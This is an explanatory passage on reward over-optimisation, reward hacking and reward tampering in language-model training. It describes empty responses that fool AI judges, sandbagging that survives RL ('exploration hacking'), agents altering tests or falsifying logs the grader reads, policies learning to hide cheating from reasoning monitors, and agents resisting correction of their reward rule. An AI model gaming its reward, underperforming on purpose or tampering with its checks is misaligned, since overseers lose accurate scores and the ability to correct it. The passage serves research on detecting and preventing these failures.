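As the penalty weakens, the average score keeps rising, while the true reward rises slightly and then falls almost to zero. The reward model gives C the same score in every row. The reward model's error existed before training, and developers could have found it by scoring C themselves. D might well fool a human, but no human reads it during the run, and it becomes rarer.

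The true reward can rise at first because C starts out rare. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule that, early in training, a feature's frequency changes in proportion to its covariance with the reward among answers to the same prompt. For a single answer, this covariance is its probability times how far its reward exceeds the average. It starts at 0.091 for A and 0.018 for C, so A gains probability about five times as fast despite its much lower score. C's growth speeds up as it becomes more common.

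OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a harmless case in deployed models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the signal gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI applied this reward only to the Nerdy personality, but the habit spread to answers given without that personality. OpenAI does not specify what kind of scorer produced the signal. Its account describes a policy that learned a flaw in the scoring, with no sign that the policy caused the flaw.

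The developers eventually removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. The outputs led to this change in the scoring rule because people noticed them. No update rewarded the policy for causing the change, which worked against the behaviour that had scored well. Reusing model-written answers as training data instead passed the habit on to later models.

### The first over-optimisation curves

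To see when optimisation against a reward model starts to do harm, researchers need a measure of true quality throughout training. Human ratings would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against the proxies and tracked its gold score, which they did not use in the updates.

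One way of optimising was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's weights alone. The policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The KL divergence of this procedure from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n. The other way was reinforcement learning with PPO, without a KL penalty in most runs. With d again as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

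best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between methods and can vary with the reward model. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) under best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) under reinforcement learning. The whole gain has disappeared at four times the peak's KL divergence under best-of-n, and at about 7.4 times under reinforcement learning.

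Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. They acknowledge that their reinforcement learning formula cannot hold at the very start of training, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning also needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a given KL divergence does not represent the same amount of optimisation in both methods.

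Larger reward models did better in the reinforcement learning runs. The coefficient a hardly depended on the reward model's size, but b fell smoothly as size increased, so the gold score peaked higher and at a larger KL divergence. More comparisons also raised the gold score once there were more than about 2,000, but the researchers found no clean formula for this effect. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher gold score, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The researchers tried only these two policy sizes.

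Random error in the scores cannot explain the decline. If true quality and the error are independent and normally distributed, the expected true gain is a fixed share of the proxy gain, equal to the variance of quality divided by the sum of the two variances. With equal variances, half the proxy gain is real. This would slow progress, but true quality would still rise whenever the proxy score did. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers that, like C, are unlike those the proxy was trained on, so its scores are no longer related to quality. They also warn that their policies were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that could.

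### Newer reward models and larger datasets

The missing formula for data has a candidate. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no method can improve the expected reward by more than

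σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and contain no information about the rest. The best possible choice is therefore the highest of about 2pM relevant draws, and the maximum of N normal draws grows only as the square root of log N. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit by just 37%. A developer who allows a KL divergence well above log(pM) gains nothing from the extra room and risks over-optimisation. The bound itself gives a ceiling, though, and does not say how far a poor proxy can pull quality down.

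Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The best achievable gold score grew much more slowly than M or √M. With the smallest proxy, they could not distinguish growth with √(log M) from growth with log M, so the exact form is less certain than the diminishing returns. They selected and reweighted existing samples rather than training policies.

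In their rent-seeking study, Wang and colleagues trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters with a KL penalty. They measured true quality with a gold score, the average of two larger reward models. The proxy score rose steadily, while the gold score rose and then levelled off. By the end, 41% to 66% of the proxy gain was not matched by a gain in the gold score, but the gold score never fell more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. So most of the late training was wasted rather than harmful, at least by this measure.

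The averages do not show how differently policies behaved when trained against different proxies. The researchers built one proxy on Qwen3 and another on Llama 3.2, using comparisons from the same pool, and chose the two so that each ordered 79.8% of held-out pairs correctly. They asked the trained policies about roughly 300 studies, laws, novels and other things that do not exist. Policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95% before reinforcement learning. Policies trained against the Llama proxy did so in only 17% and 30%, but they had mostly stopped answering. They left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up instead. A reward model's accuracy on stored pairs is evidently a poor guide to what a policy will learn from it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026)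 describes the difficulty in statistical terms as making decisions with a misspecified model. Developers first estimate the objective from data and then optimise it adaptively.

An error spreads only if it gives some answers an advantage over others. Both proxies gave similar scores to answers that went along with a user's wrong suggestion and answers that did not, and the policies' tendency to go along hardly changed. A reward model also rated outputs from policies built on its own base model about 0.1 standard deviations higher, but training against it gave those policies no extra advantage. This may be because adding the same bonus to every answer cancels out in the formula for the optimal policy.

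Better reward models help. As the proxy's training data grew from 5,000 pairs to 20,000 and then 80,000, the share of the proxy gain that the gold score did not match under best-of-64 sampling fell from 42% to 25% and then 17%. In the forecasting study, Wang and colleagues switched policies to better reward models partway through training. The gold score rose under all three replacements and the unmatched part of the score fell, but answers also became longer and more heavily formatted.

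Short trial runs can mislead developers about such changes. The same study edited reward models to raise or lower the scores for headers, lists and other features, and ranked the edits by how far the proxy score exceeded the gold score. The ranking after 30 steps was roughly the reverse of the ranking after 200, but the three replacement models stayed in the same order.

### What a KL penalty can prevent

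Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked like early stopping. It made the gold score settle sooner, but at any given KL divergence the score was the same with or without it. They caution that this result may depend on their settings. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau in their rent-seeking experiments to the penalty. In single runs, the gold score fell from its peak by 0.067 standard deviations with β = 0.001 and by at most 0.007 with β = 0.01 or 0.05. The two accounts are compatible, since a policy held near the start of the curve never reaches the steep decline.

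Real training also stops well short of the theoretical optimum. At β = 0.005, the formula multiplies an answer's probability by e²⁰⁰ for every extra point of reward, which would put nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring string the reference policy can produce. In the forecasting study, Wang and colleagues raised the reward for formatting and trained with three values of β. The policy's initial response did not depend on β. Under the formula, halving β should double the eventual response, but the response grew by about half after the first halving and a quarter after the second. Wang and colleagues suggest that the optimisation itself restrains the policy as if β were larger, though the pattern did not hold when they lowered a reward. These results come from one policy with 1.7 billion parameters.

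A more basic limitation is the size of the reward model's errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially with their size, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high reward while its answers are no more useful than the reference model's. Suppose one in 100 million of the reference model's answers scores 10,000 points too high. A policy that gives such answers a total probability of 1% raises its average score by 100 points, with a KL divergence from the reference of only about 0.13, and the other 99% of its answers can be unchanged. With light-tailed errors, a policy can't do this, because answers with huge errors are so improbable under the reference model that producing them often enough would require too much KL divergence.

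Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found the scores consistent with light tails. Their theorem also shows only that such policies exist, and a training run would still have to find one. A run of 307,200 samples would almost certainly not include a one-in-100-million answer unless earlier updates had made it much more common. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to treat a small KL divergence as proof of safety, but it is weak evidence that current runs are about to fail this way.

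The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists other ways to limit the damage, including pessimistic scores for unfamiliar answers, bounds on the reward and early stopping. It argues that developers need to combine limits on drift with changes to the reward, since neither is enough alone.

### Ensembles and reward models that adapt

Developers can also score each answer with several reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways to combine the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average adjusted for how much the models disagree. Suppose only one of three reward models overrates C by two points and the others rate it level with B. Averaging puts C 0.67 above B, and its share of the optimal policy at β = 0.5 drops from 25% to 2.3%. Taking the lowest score reduces it to 0.6%. If all three models overrate C equally,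 neither method helps and C stays at 25%.

The benefit of combining reward models depends on whether their errors are independent. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains on a proxy reward carry over to the true reward when the two are close enough on the base model's outputs, which an average of reward models can achieve if their errors cancel. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that disagreement among reward models cannot reveal an error they all share, and that models with similar training data and architectures add little information.

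Experiments with combining reward models have had mixed results. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that different ways of combining them performed similarly over repeated rounds of training, with larger models benefiting more. In the rent-seeking study, taking the lower score of two proxies from different model families worked less well than using a single proxy. AI judges preferred the resulting policy's answers to those of the policy before reinforcement learning 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% for the single proxy. Both models in that ensemble were small, so the result is weak evidence about larger ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used an ensemble of language models that grade answers, and found that the ensemble's reward kept rising late in training while true accuracy fell.

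*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes a reward model that adapts during training to the policy's internal states instead of staying frozen, so that the policy cannot keep exploiting the same pattern. The paper describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Adapting the reward model might well reduce over-optimisation, but it also adds an arrow from the policy to the scoring rule. A developer who adopts this approach can therefore no longer use the graph of a frozen reward model to rule out an incentive for the policy to influence that rule.

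### Influence through the choice of samples

The formula for the optimal policy covers every possible answer, but training updates the policy using only answers it has sampled. An answer with a probability of 1% has about an 8% chance of appearing in a group of eight samples. If a type of answer keeps a one-in-a-million probability on every prompt throughout training, it has about a one-in-four chance of appearing at all in 307,200 samples. Until one is sampled, a high reward for that type of answer has no direct effect on the policy.

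If all the answers in a group are identical, they receive the same score and GRPO has nothing to compare. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) explains that the reward then provides no signal and only the KL penalty remains. The policy can therefore affect what it learns through the answers it produces, even though it cannot change how they are scored.

Training on the reward gives a policy no incentive to use this influence strategically. An update credits each answer for its own score, not for keeping another answer out of the batch, and a policy that avoids its highest-scoring answers gets less reward. A habit of avoiding them would have to come from somewhere else, such as earlier training. Reinforcement learning might then fail to remove the habit, because the policy never samples the answers that would correct it. A policy could also avoid one kind of high-scoring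 answer and write another kind that scores just as well, and its rewards would then look normal.

Jang and colleagues define exploration hacking as a model strategically changing what it tries during training to affect the result. Their clearest evidence comes from models they fine-tuned to underperform on selected tasks. Some of these models kept underperforming through further reinforcement learning meant to bring out the ability, while still doing well on related tasks. Monitoring could detect them, and fine-tuning on examples of good performance quickly restored the ability. This shows that the behaviour can survive training once it exists, but not that ordinary training produces it.

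The researchers also tested current frontier models without this fine-tuning. Some reasoned explicitly about holding back when they had enough information about their training. They did so more often when they came across this information in their environment than when it was in their instructions. Jang and colleagues conclude that these models are limited more by how readily they act on such a strategy than by their ability to devise one.

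## A fixed AI judge as the source of reward

A frozen reward model scores each output without giving reasons. Developers can instead instruct a language model, in plain words, to grade or compare outputs. This is now common. OpenAI writes that AI "usually" evaluates a model's actions when developers use goal-oriented reinforcement learning to encourage aligned behaviour. What the policy can influence depends on whether the AI judge finishes grading before the training run begins or grades outputs during it.

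### Labels from a judge and scores from a judge

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used a judge to produce labels. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm, so they wrote about ten principles in ordinary language, which they called a constitution. A helpful model answered prompts that invited harmful replies, criticised its answers in the light of these principles and rewrote them. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers and had it write two new answers to each harmful prompt. A judge then received each pair as a multiple-choice question that asked which answer was better according to a principle. Bai and colleagues mixed the judge's choices with human labels for helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and used that reward model for reinforcement learning. The graph is

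principles and judge's weights → judge's verdicts → labels → reward model's weights → scores ← policy's outputs

The judge is not used once reinforcement learning starts. An ordinary frozen reward model scores the policy's answers, so the policy cannot influence the judge. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes using an AI judge as replacing the probability that a human prefers one answer with the probability that an AI does. Any bias in the judge therefore passes into the labels and then into the reward model.

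In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared this approach, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), with reinforcement learning from human feedback. For each pair of answers, they recorded the probabilities that their judge, a PaLM 2 model, gave to "1" and "2", so a label could be 60/40 rather than a single verdict. The order of the answers affected the verdict, especially with smaller judges, so they asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Human evaluators preferred the RLAIF policy's summaries to those of the fine-tuned starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained on human labels. The difference was not statistically significant. In a test of harmless dialogue, evaluators rated 88% of the RLAIF policy's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the policy trained on human labels.

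Lee and colleagues also tried a direct version without a reward model. Their reason was that a reward model goes stale, because it learns from the starting policy's outputs while the policy moves on to different ones. In direct RLAIF, the judge reads each output during training and rates it from 1 to 10. The score is the average grade, weighted by the judge's probabilities:

s(y | x) = Σ i · P(i | x, y), summed over i = 1 to 10

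The researchers then rescale s to lie between −1 and 1. If the judge reasons before grading, the graph is

policy → output → judge's reasoning → score → next update of the policy

judge's weights and instructions → judge's reasoning → score

Evaluators preferred the direct version's summaries 74% of the time over the starting model's and 60% of the time over those from a policy trained through a reward model with a judge of the same size. For the dialogue task, the judge was the same checkpoint the policy started from. It stayed fixed while the policy changed, so the policy was not grading its own outputs with its current weights.

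Because the score is an average, an output can score higher without changing the judge's most likely grade. Suppose the judge gives D, the wrong but convincing answer, a 6 with probability 0.7 and an 8 with probability 0.3, for a score of 6.6. If an added sentence changes those probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the score rises to 6.8, although 6 is still the most likely grade. A linear rescaling turns the 0.2 gain into 0.044. Under the formula for the optimal policy, this multiplies the probability of the version with the extra sentence, relative to the version without it, by 1.09 when β is 0.5 and by 2.4 when β is 0.05.

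### What stays fixed and what the output causes

Developers call a judge frozen when its weights and instructions stay the same, but the judge still produces new reasoning about each output after reading it. When collecting labels, Lee and colleagues made this reasoning explicit by asking the judge for a rationale, then adding it to the original prompt and asking for the verdict. In a direct setup with the same two steps, the output affects the score through the rationale. The graphical criterion then allows an instrumental control incentive on the judge's reasoning, but not on its weights or instructions.

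The judge also reads both its instructions and the answer it grades as text, so it may mistake a sentence in the answer for part of its instructions. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys attacks that steer the verdict this way.

The function from outputs to scores stays the same even when a manipulative answer leads the judge to stop applying the developers' criteria to that answer. If each grading starts from a blank context, output B has the same expected score before and after the judge reads the manipulative answer. A numerical reward model also computes internal values that depend on the output, and nobody counts a strange internal value as an edit to the model. The formula for the optimal policy applies to a judge too, with r as the judge's average score for an output over all the lines of reasoning it might produce.

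So the judge's error is the same in kind as a reward model's, at least as far as influence goes, but it can differ greatly in size. A reward model that overrates apologies may still mark down an apologetic answer for being wrong, whereas a judge that follows an instruction in the answer may give full marks regardless of quality. However, if the judge's scores are limited to between −1 and 1, no error can exceed two points, which rules out the unlimited errors behind Kwa and colleagues' theorem. This limit helps little when β is small, since a two-point advantage multiplies an answer's relative probability by e⁴⁰ at β = 0.05.

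A human rater's judgment has the same position in the graph: the output causes the judgment, which causes the score. But a person also remembers earlier answers, and may become suspicious of the tenth similar one or slowly come to like their style. A judge with a blank context applies the same weights and instructions to every answer, so an output can influence its judgment of that answer but not its standards for later ones. It also never learns from being fooled, though developers can at least investigate the mistake. Bai and colleagues value written reasoning partly because it makes the judge's decisions explicit. Developers can also delete a suspicious sentence and run the grading again, whereas a human rater would remember having read it.

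If the judge's own training went wrong, the fault carries over into its scores, and the policy trained on those scores inherits the fault without having any influence over it. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a September 2026 report from a Chinese technology site, covers an OpenAI guideline that training pipelines should make it easy to find every later use of a misaligned model, including its use as a grader.

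### A policy that learned to hand in empty answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear failure of a fixed judge during training. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received a question, a correct reference answer and the policy's response, and replied yes or no to whether the response matched the reference. The policy earned a reward of 1 for yes and 0 for no. In one run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence from the reference policy surged. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only stock phrases that normally introduce a solution, which the judge consistently accepted.

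Ordinary solutions begin with such phrases, which is probably why the policy found this so easily. It only had to stop writing early, rather than discover a bizarre string like C.

To see how widespread the weakness was, Zhao and colleagues wrote ten fixed responses without content, some of them stock openings and others just punctuation or a blank space. They submitted these to a range of judges on five sets of questions, from school arithmetic to general knowledge. For most of the judges, they also measured agreement with people on 500 ordinary answers, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

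| Judge | Empty responses accepted, average | Highest rate for one response on one question set | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | not reported |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not reported |
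| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on the same data plus 20,000 empty answers | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

The judge from the collapsed run agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did. The 500 answers were all a model's attempts to solve the problems, so they could not show how the judge would score a response with no content. Choosing a reward model by its accuracy on stored pairs has the same problem. All of these judges are now old, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current ones fail on the same ten responses.

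Larger judges were not reliably safer. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, accepted the fewest empty responses, but its agreement with people was only 0.10. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had low error rates and agreed well with people, but the error rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

An empty response's acceptance rate matters for training only relative to the average reward for honest attempts. On school arithmetic, the 72-billion-parameter judge accepted one of the empty responses 90.9% of the time. A policy that solved 80% of those problems would average a reward of 0.80 for trying and 0.91 for giving that response, so training would push it towards giving the empty response. If the policy already solved 95%, training would favour trying. This may partly explain why some runs collapse and others do not, although Zhao and colleagues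 do not test it.

### Teaching the judge to say no

To make a judge that is harder to fool, Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 answers that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had already marked right or wrong. They sampled 20,000 of these examples, had GPT-4o-mini write new solutions to the questions, and kept only the first sentence of each solution. They labelled these sentences wrong because a first sentence usually states a plan without solving anything. They then fine-tuned models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on all 180,000 examples. The ten test responses did not appear among the new examples, yet the smaller judge accepted them 0.1% of the time on average and the larger one 0.8%.

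The empty examples account for only part of the reduction. Fine-tuning the same 7-billion-parameter model on the original 160,000 answers had already lowered the rate from 12.6% to 1.1%, though the fine-tuned judge also used a different prompt. The labels in that dataset came from the judge that accepted two-thirds of the empty responses, so a model can evidently learn to grade ordinary answers from another judge without also learning to accept empty ones.

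Zhao and colleagues report no training run against the new judge, so the main open question is whether a policy would find another way to fool it. Ten fixed responses are a much weaker test than a policy that tries hundreds of thousands of answers and reinforces whatever works. When the researchers searched for phrases similar to the ones they knew, they found another that GPT-4o accepted on 16.1% of arithmetic questions, which shows that there are more such responses to find. A small error rate can also matter more than it seems on hard questions. If all the honest answers in a group of eight fail, a single accepted empty response is the only one that earns any reward, and the update favours it.

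Asking the judge to reason first helps on ordinary outputs. Bai and colleagues found that reasoning made large models considerably better at picking the more helpful, honest or harmless of two answers, and Lee and colleagues found that it consistently brought the judge's labels closer to human ones. The results were mixed for empty responses. Zhao and colleagues had judges reason five times and take a majority vote. The 72-billion-parameter judge's average acceptance rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but the 7-billion-parameter judge's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. On school arithmetic, the smaller judge's rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6%.

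Voting alone cannot explain that jump. If votes are independent, a majority vote of five lowers an acceptance rate of 30% to 16% and raises one of 60% to 68%, so voting makes frequent mistakes only slightly more frequent. The judge's reasoning must have caused most of the increase. The judge may solve the problem while it reasons, arrive at the reference answer, and then credit the policy with that answer.

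Zhao and colleagues found further evidence for this when they showed the 72-billion-parameter judge only the response and the reference answer, without the question. Its acceptance rate on school arithmetic fell from 87.6% to zero. Without the question, the judge could not solve the problem itself. The rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of open-ended questions, where a judge often needs the question to tell whether a response is right.

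### Arrows that the grading setup adds or removes

Giving the judge a reference answer adds a fixed influence on the score, but the model's output can still affect the judge's reasoning. All the judges in the table were given the correct answer.

Rubrics, which list the criteria a good answer should meet, have a similar effect. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes rubric-based rewards as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks whose answers cannot be checked mechanically. Narrow criteria may give a judge less opportunity to reward something irrelevant, but the judge still has to read the output to decide whether it meets them. The policy cannot affect a rubric that developers finish before the run, but if a model writes or revises the rubric after seeing the policy's outputs, those outputs can change the criteria for later answers, and the scoring rule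 is no longer fixed.

When a judge grades several outputs in one context, each output can affect the others' scores. Lee and colleagues found that the order of two answers can change a judge's verdict, so the verdict depends on more than the merits of each answer. In reinforcement learning, a shared context can create an incentive to lower the other outputs' scores. Suppose a judge reads eight answers to a prompt together, and one contains text that lowers the scores of the other seven by 0.1 each. That answer's own score stays the same, but its lead over the others grows by 0.1, which makes it more probable after an RLOO update than it would otherwise be. GRPO creates a slightly weaker version of the same incentive. Grading each answer separately removes it.

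If a judge keeps notes from one grading to the next, an output can change the notes and, through them, the scores of later outputs. The same answer may then earn a different score later even though the judge's weights have not changed, so the formula for the optimal policy no longer applies. Updates that credit each answer only with its own score do not reward changes to the notes, but selection among several runs might, as in Krueger and colleagues' experiment.

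To establish that a judge is fixed, developers therefore need to confirm both that its weights have not changed and that its input for each grading contains only the prompt, the output and material chosen before the run.

### Hiding the policy's reasoning from the grader

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers must decide whether the judge reads it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, and offers initial guidelines. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models do not learn to evade monitoring of that reasoning.

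With a grader that reads everything, the graph has two routes to the score:

policy → reasoning → answer → score

policy → reasoning → score

If the reasoning is hidden from the grader, how it looks can't affect the score. The reasoning can still raise the score by leading to a better answer, which is its purpose.

If a policy writes down its plan to cheat on a programming task, a grader that reads the plan lowers the score. The policy can then raise its score by giving up the cheating, or by cheating as before and leaving out the plan. If the grader cannot detect the cheating from the code, both changes raise the score equally, so the update does not favour honesty. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model is easier to monitor when it states its intention to cheat than when it leaves it out.

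A grader that sees only the answer gives a less accurate score, because it will reward some cheating that is obvious from the reasoning but invisible in the answer. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI also wants developers to tune graders to penalise attempts to exploit the training environment. Under the rule on reasoning, those graders have to recognise an exploit from what the model did. A separate monitor can still read the reasoning and alert people, who can fix the environment or pause the run. But if developers turn the monitor's alerts into a penalty, the model's reasoning will affect its reward again.

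Hiding the reasoning from the judge also does not guarantee that it stays informative. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so a policy that learns to write answers that conceal a shortcut may begin to conceal it in its reasoning as well.

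## Agents with tools and a reward that is fixed only on paper

In the training setups described so far, a policy can only write text for something else to score. Many current models also act as agents that run commands, edit files and use other computers over a network. Developers may intend to keep the scoring rule frozen while they train an agent, but the agent's commands may be able to change it. For example, if the tests that grade a program are stored next to it, an agent that can edit the program may be able to edit the tests too.

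### Arrows that the training plan leaves out

In the graph for a frozen reward model, no arrow runs from the policy's outputs to the reward model's weights. For an agent with tools, the graph may look like this:

policy → commands → finished work → score

policy → commands → scoring rule → score

policy → commands → records that the grader reads → score

Developers want the agent to raise its score only through the finished work. But if its commands can reach the files or servers that hold the scoring rule or the records, the graphical criterion also allows an instrumental control incentive on the rule or records it can reach.

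Developers can prevent an agent from changing the reward rule by protecting it. *Maco-RL* (2026), which trains agents on a mixture of tasks, isolated and restored protected test files so that an agent's changes to them could not affect the final score. Most of the cheating seen before then was simpler and left the rule unchanged, with agents copying existing solutions they found in the environment.

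Protected tests can still accept incorrect patches. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to write patches that pass the original tests without fixing the problem. Averaged over three runs, the model wrote patches that passed but behaved differently from the correct fix on 57.8% of 49 real programming tasks. Accepting such a patch is the same kind of error as a frozen reward model overrating a bad answer.

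Whether training rewards an edit to the scoring rule depends on which scores the edit changes. If an agent alters the tests and then passes them in the same attempt, the update reinforces the edit. An edit on a shared server might instead raise the scores of later attempts, but the update does not credit those gains to the edit. Under RLOO and GRPO, if an edit adds the same amount to every score in a group, that amount cancels out. Giving each attempt a fresh copy of the environment prevents edits from affecting other attempts, but an agent can still alter the tests within its own attempt and be rewarded for it.

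The formula for the optimal policy gives some idea of when such edits would become common. Suppose a passing attempt scores 1 and a failing one 0. If every attempt starts from the same environment, the score is a fixed function of the agent's commands, even when those commands alter the tests. The formula multiplies the probability of every passing attempt by the same factor, so the ratio of honest to tampered passes is the same as in the reference policy. If the reference policy solves a task in 30% of attempts and alters the tests in 0.1%, tampering accounts for about 0.3% of passes after training. If it solves the task in only 0.01% of attempts and tampers at the same rate, tampering accounts for about 91%. Real training may settle on whichever method it samples first, but the calculation suggests that developers should worry most about tasks that the agent can hardly solve or that have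 no solution.

### Tampering with the rule, its feedback or its inputs

In this calculation, altering the tests is another way to pass. Everitt and colleagues likewise argue in their paper on reward tampering that one can identify tampering with a reward function only after deciding which part of the environment counts as that function and how the designers meant it to change. They write the observed reward at time t as R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state of the world and Θₜ is the parameters of the reward rule in force at that time. The intended reward is R(Sₜ; Θ\*). Designers hope that Θₜ will match Θ\* as long as certain conditions hold, such as the agent leaving the source code alone. An agent tampers with the reward function when it influences Θₜ by breaking such a condition.

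They also count interference with feedback as reward-function tampering, since it changes Θₜ indirectly. Input tampering distorts the reward function's input without changing Θₜ. One of their hypothetical examples is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver and appears to have arrived without driving.

| What the agent does | What changes | Example with a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
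| Exploits an error | Only the work it hands in | It writes wrong code that the tests accept |
| Tampers with the reward function | The rule | It alters the tests |
| Tampers with feedback | The data that will shape the rule | It alters stored ratings before developers retrain the reward model |
| Tampers with inputs | The rule's information about the work | It falsifies a log that the grader reads |

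Input tampering is hard to separate from exploiting an error, and Everitt and colleagues call it a variety of gaming in which the rule is given false information. An agent that tells an AI judge it has run checks that it never ran is a borderline case. The judge's weights and instructions are intact, but the report it receives doesn't match the work. Write-protecting the judge would not help, but an independent record of the agent's commands might.

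The paper's running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the function, and standing on certain tiles changes how much rocks and diamonds are worth. An agent that maximises observed reward tampers with the function by setting both values to +1 and collects everything, including the diamonds the designers wanted.

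### Judging plans by the present rule

The remedy that Everitt and colleagues call current-reward-function optimisation goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite their own code. At time k, the agent predicts where each plan would lead and scores those future states with the rule in force at k. The quantity it maximises changes from

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ) to Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ), summed over future times t

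Suppose an agent has ten steps left and can solve one task per step for 1 point each. It could instead use one step to edit the reward rule so that every later step gives 5 points whatever the agent does. An agent that maximises observed reward compares 10 points with 45 and edits the rule. Under the present rule, the nine steps after the edit would earn at most 9 points, and only if the agent kept solving tasks, so the edit gains nothing.

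However, once the rule changes, the agent will follow the new rule and may undo its earlier work, for instance by removing its collected rocks to make room for diamonds. An agent that anticipates this change in its behaviour has a reason to prevent changes to its rule, including corrections by the developers. In the grid, such an agent avoids the user and goes on gathering rocks. An agent that plans as though it would follow the present rule forever has no reason to avoid the user or to touch the tiles, and it ends up gathering diamonds. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between these two ways of planning depends on whether it matters more to protect the rule from accidents or to let the user change it.

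They list three assumptions:

- The rule is private, so it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Otherwise an agent might change its rule to convince others that it will cooperate.
- The score at each time depends on the state of the world and not on what the rule says at that time.
- The rule carries no information about what will happen next. Without this assumption, an agent that anticipates its own changes might alter the rule to learn something from the user's reaction. An agent that plans as though its rule were permanent does not need it.

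The remedy also doesn't fix a badly designed rule or stop the agent from tampering with the rule's inputs. To address input tampering, Everitt and colleagues propose rewards that depend on the whole history of actions and observations, or on the agent's own beliefs about the world. Someone still has to design a rule that interprets the history or the beliefs correctly.

The usual reinforcement learning algorithms for language models reinforce whatever led to the score the agent received, rather than comparing predicted futures under a chosen rule. The closest practical counterpart to such a comparison is to score the agent's finished work with an untouched copy of the rule, as *Maco-RL* did by restoring the test files. This removes the benefit of editing the tests only if the agent cannot reach the copy or the program that restores it.

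When feedback keeps changing the reward function, the agent can also optimise a counterfactual reward function, the one that would have resulted if a fixed, safe policy had been acting instead. A reward model that developers train on an earlier model's answers is similar, because its labels do not depend on what the new policy does.

### Asking about an action the agent did not take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, start from the assumption that the agent can influence every channel through which people give it feedback. Their example is an assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are. It could learn to make the user easier to please. Their solution is to ask for feedback on one action while the agent carries out another:

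1. The agent observes the current state s.
2. It draws an action a from its policy, and separately draws a query k from the same policy.
3. It carries out a, which may tamper with the feedback channel.
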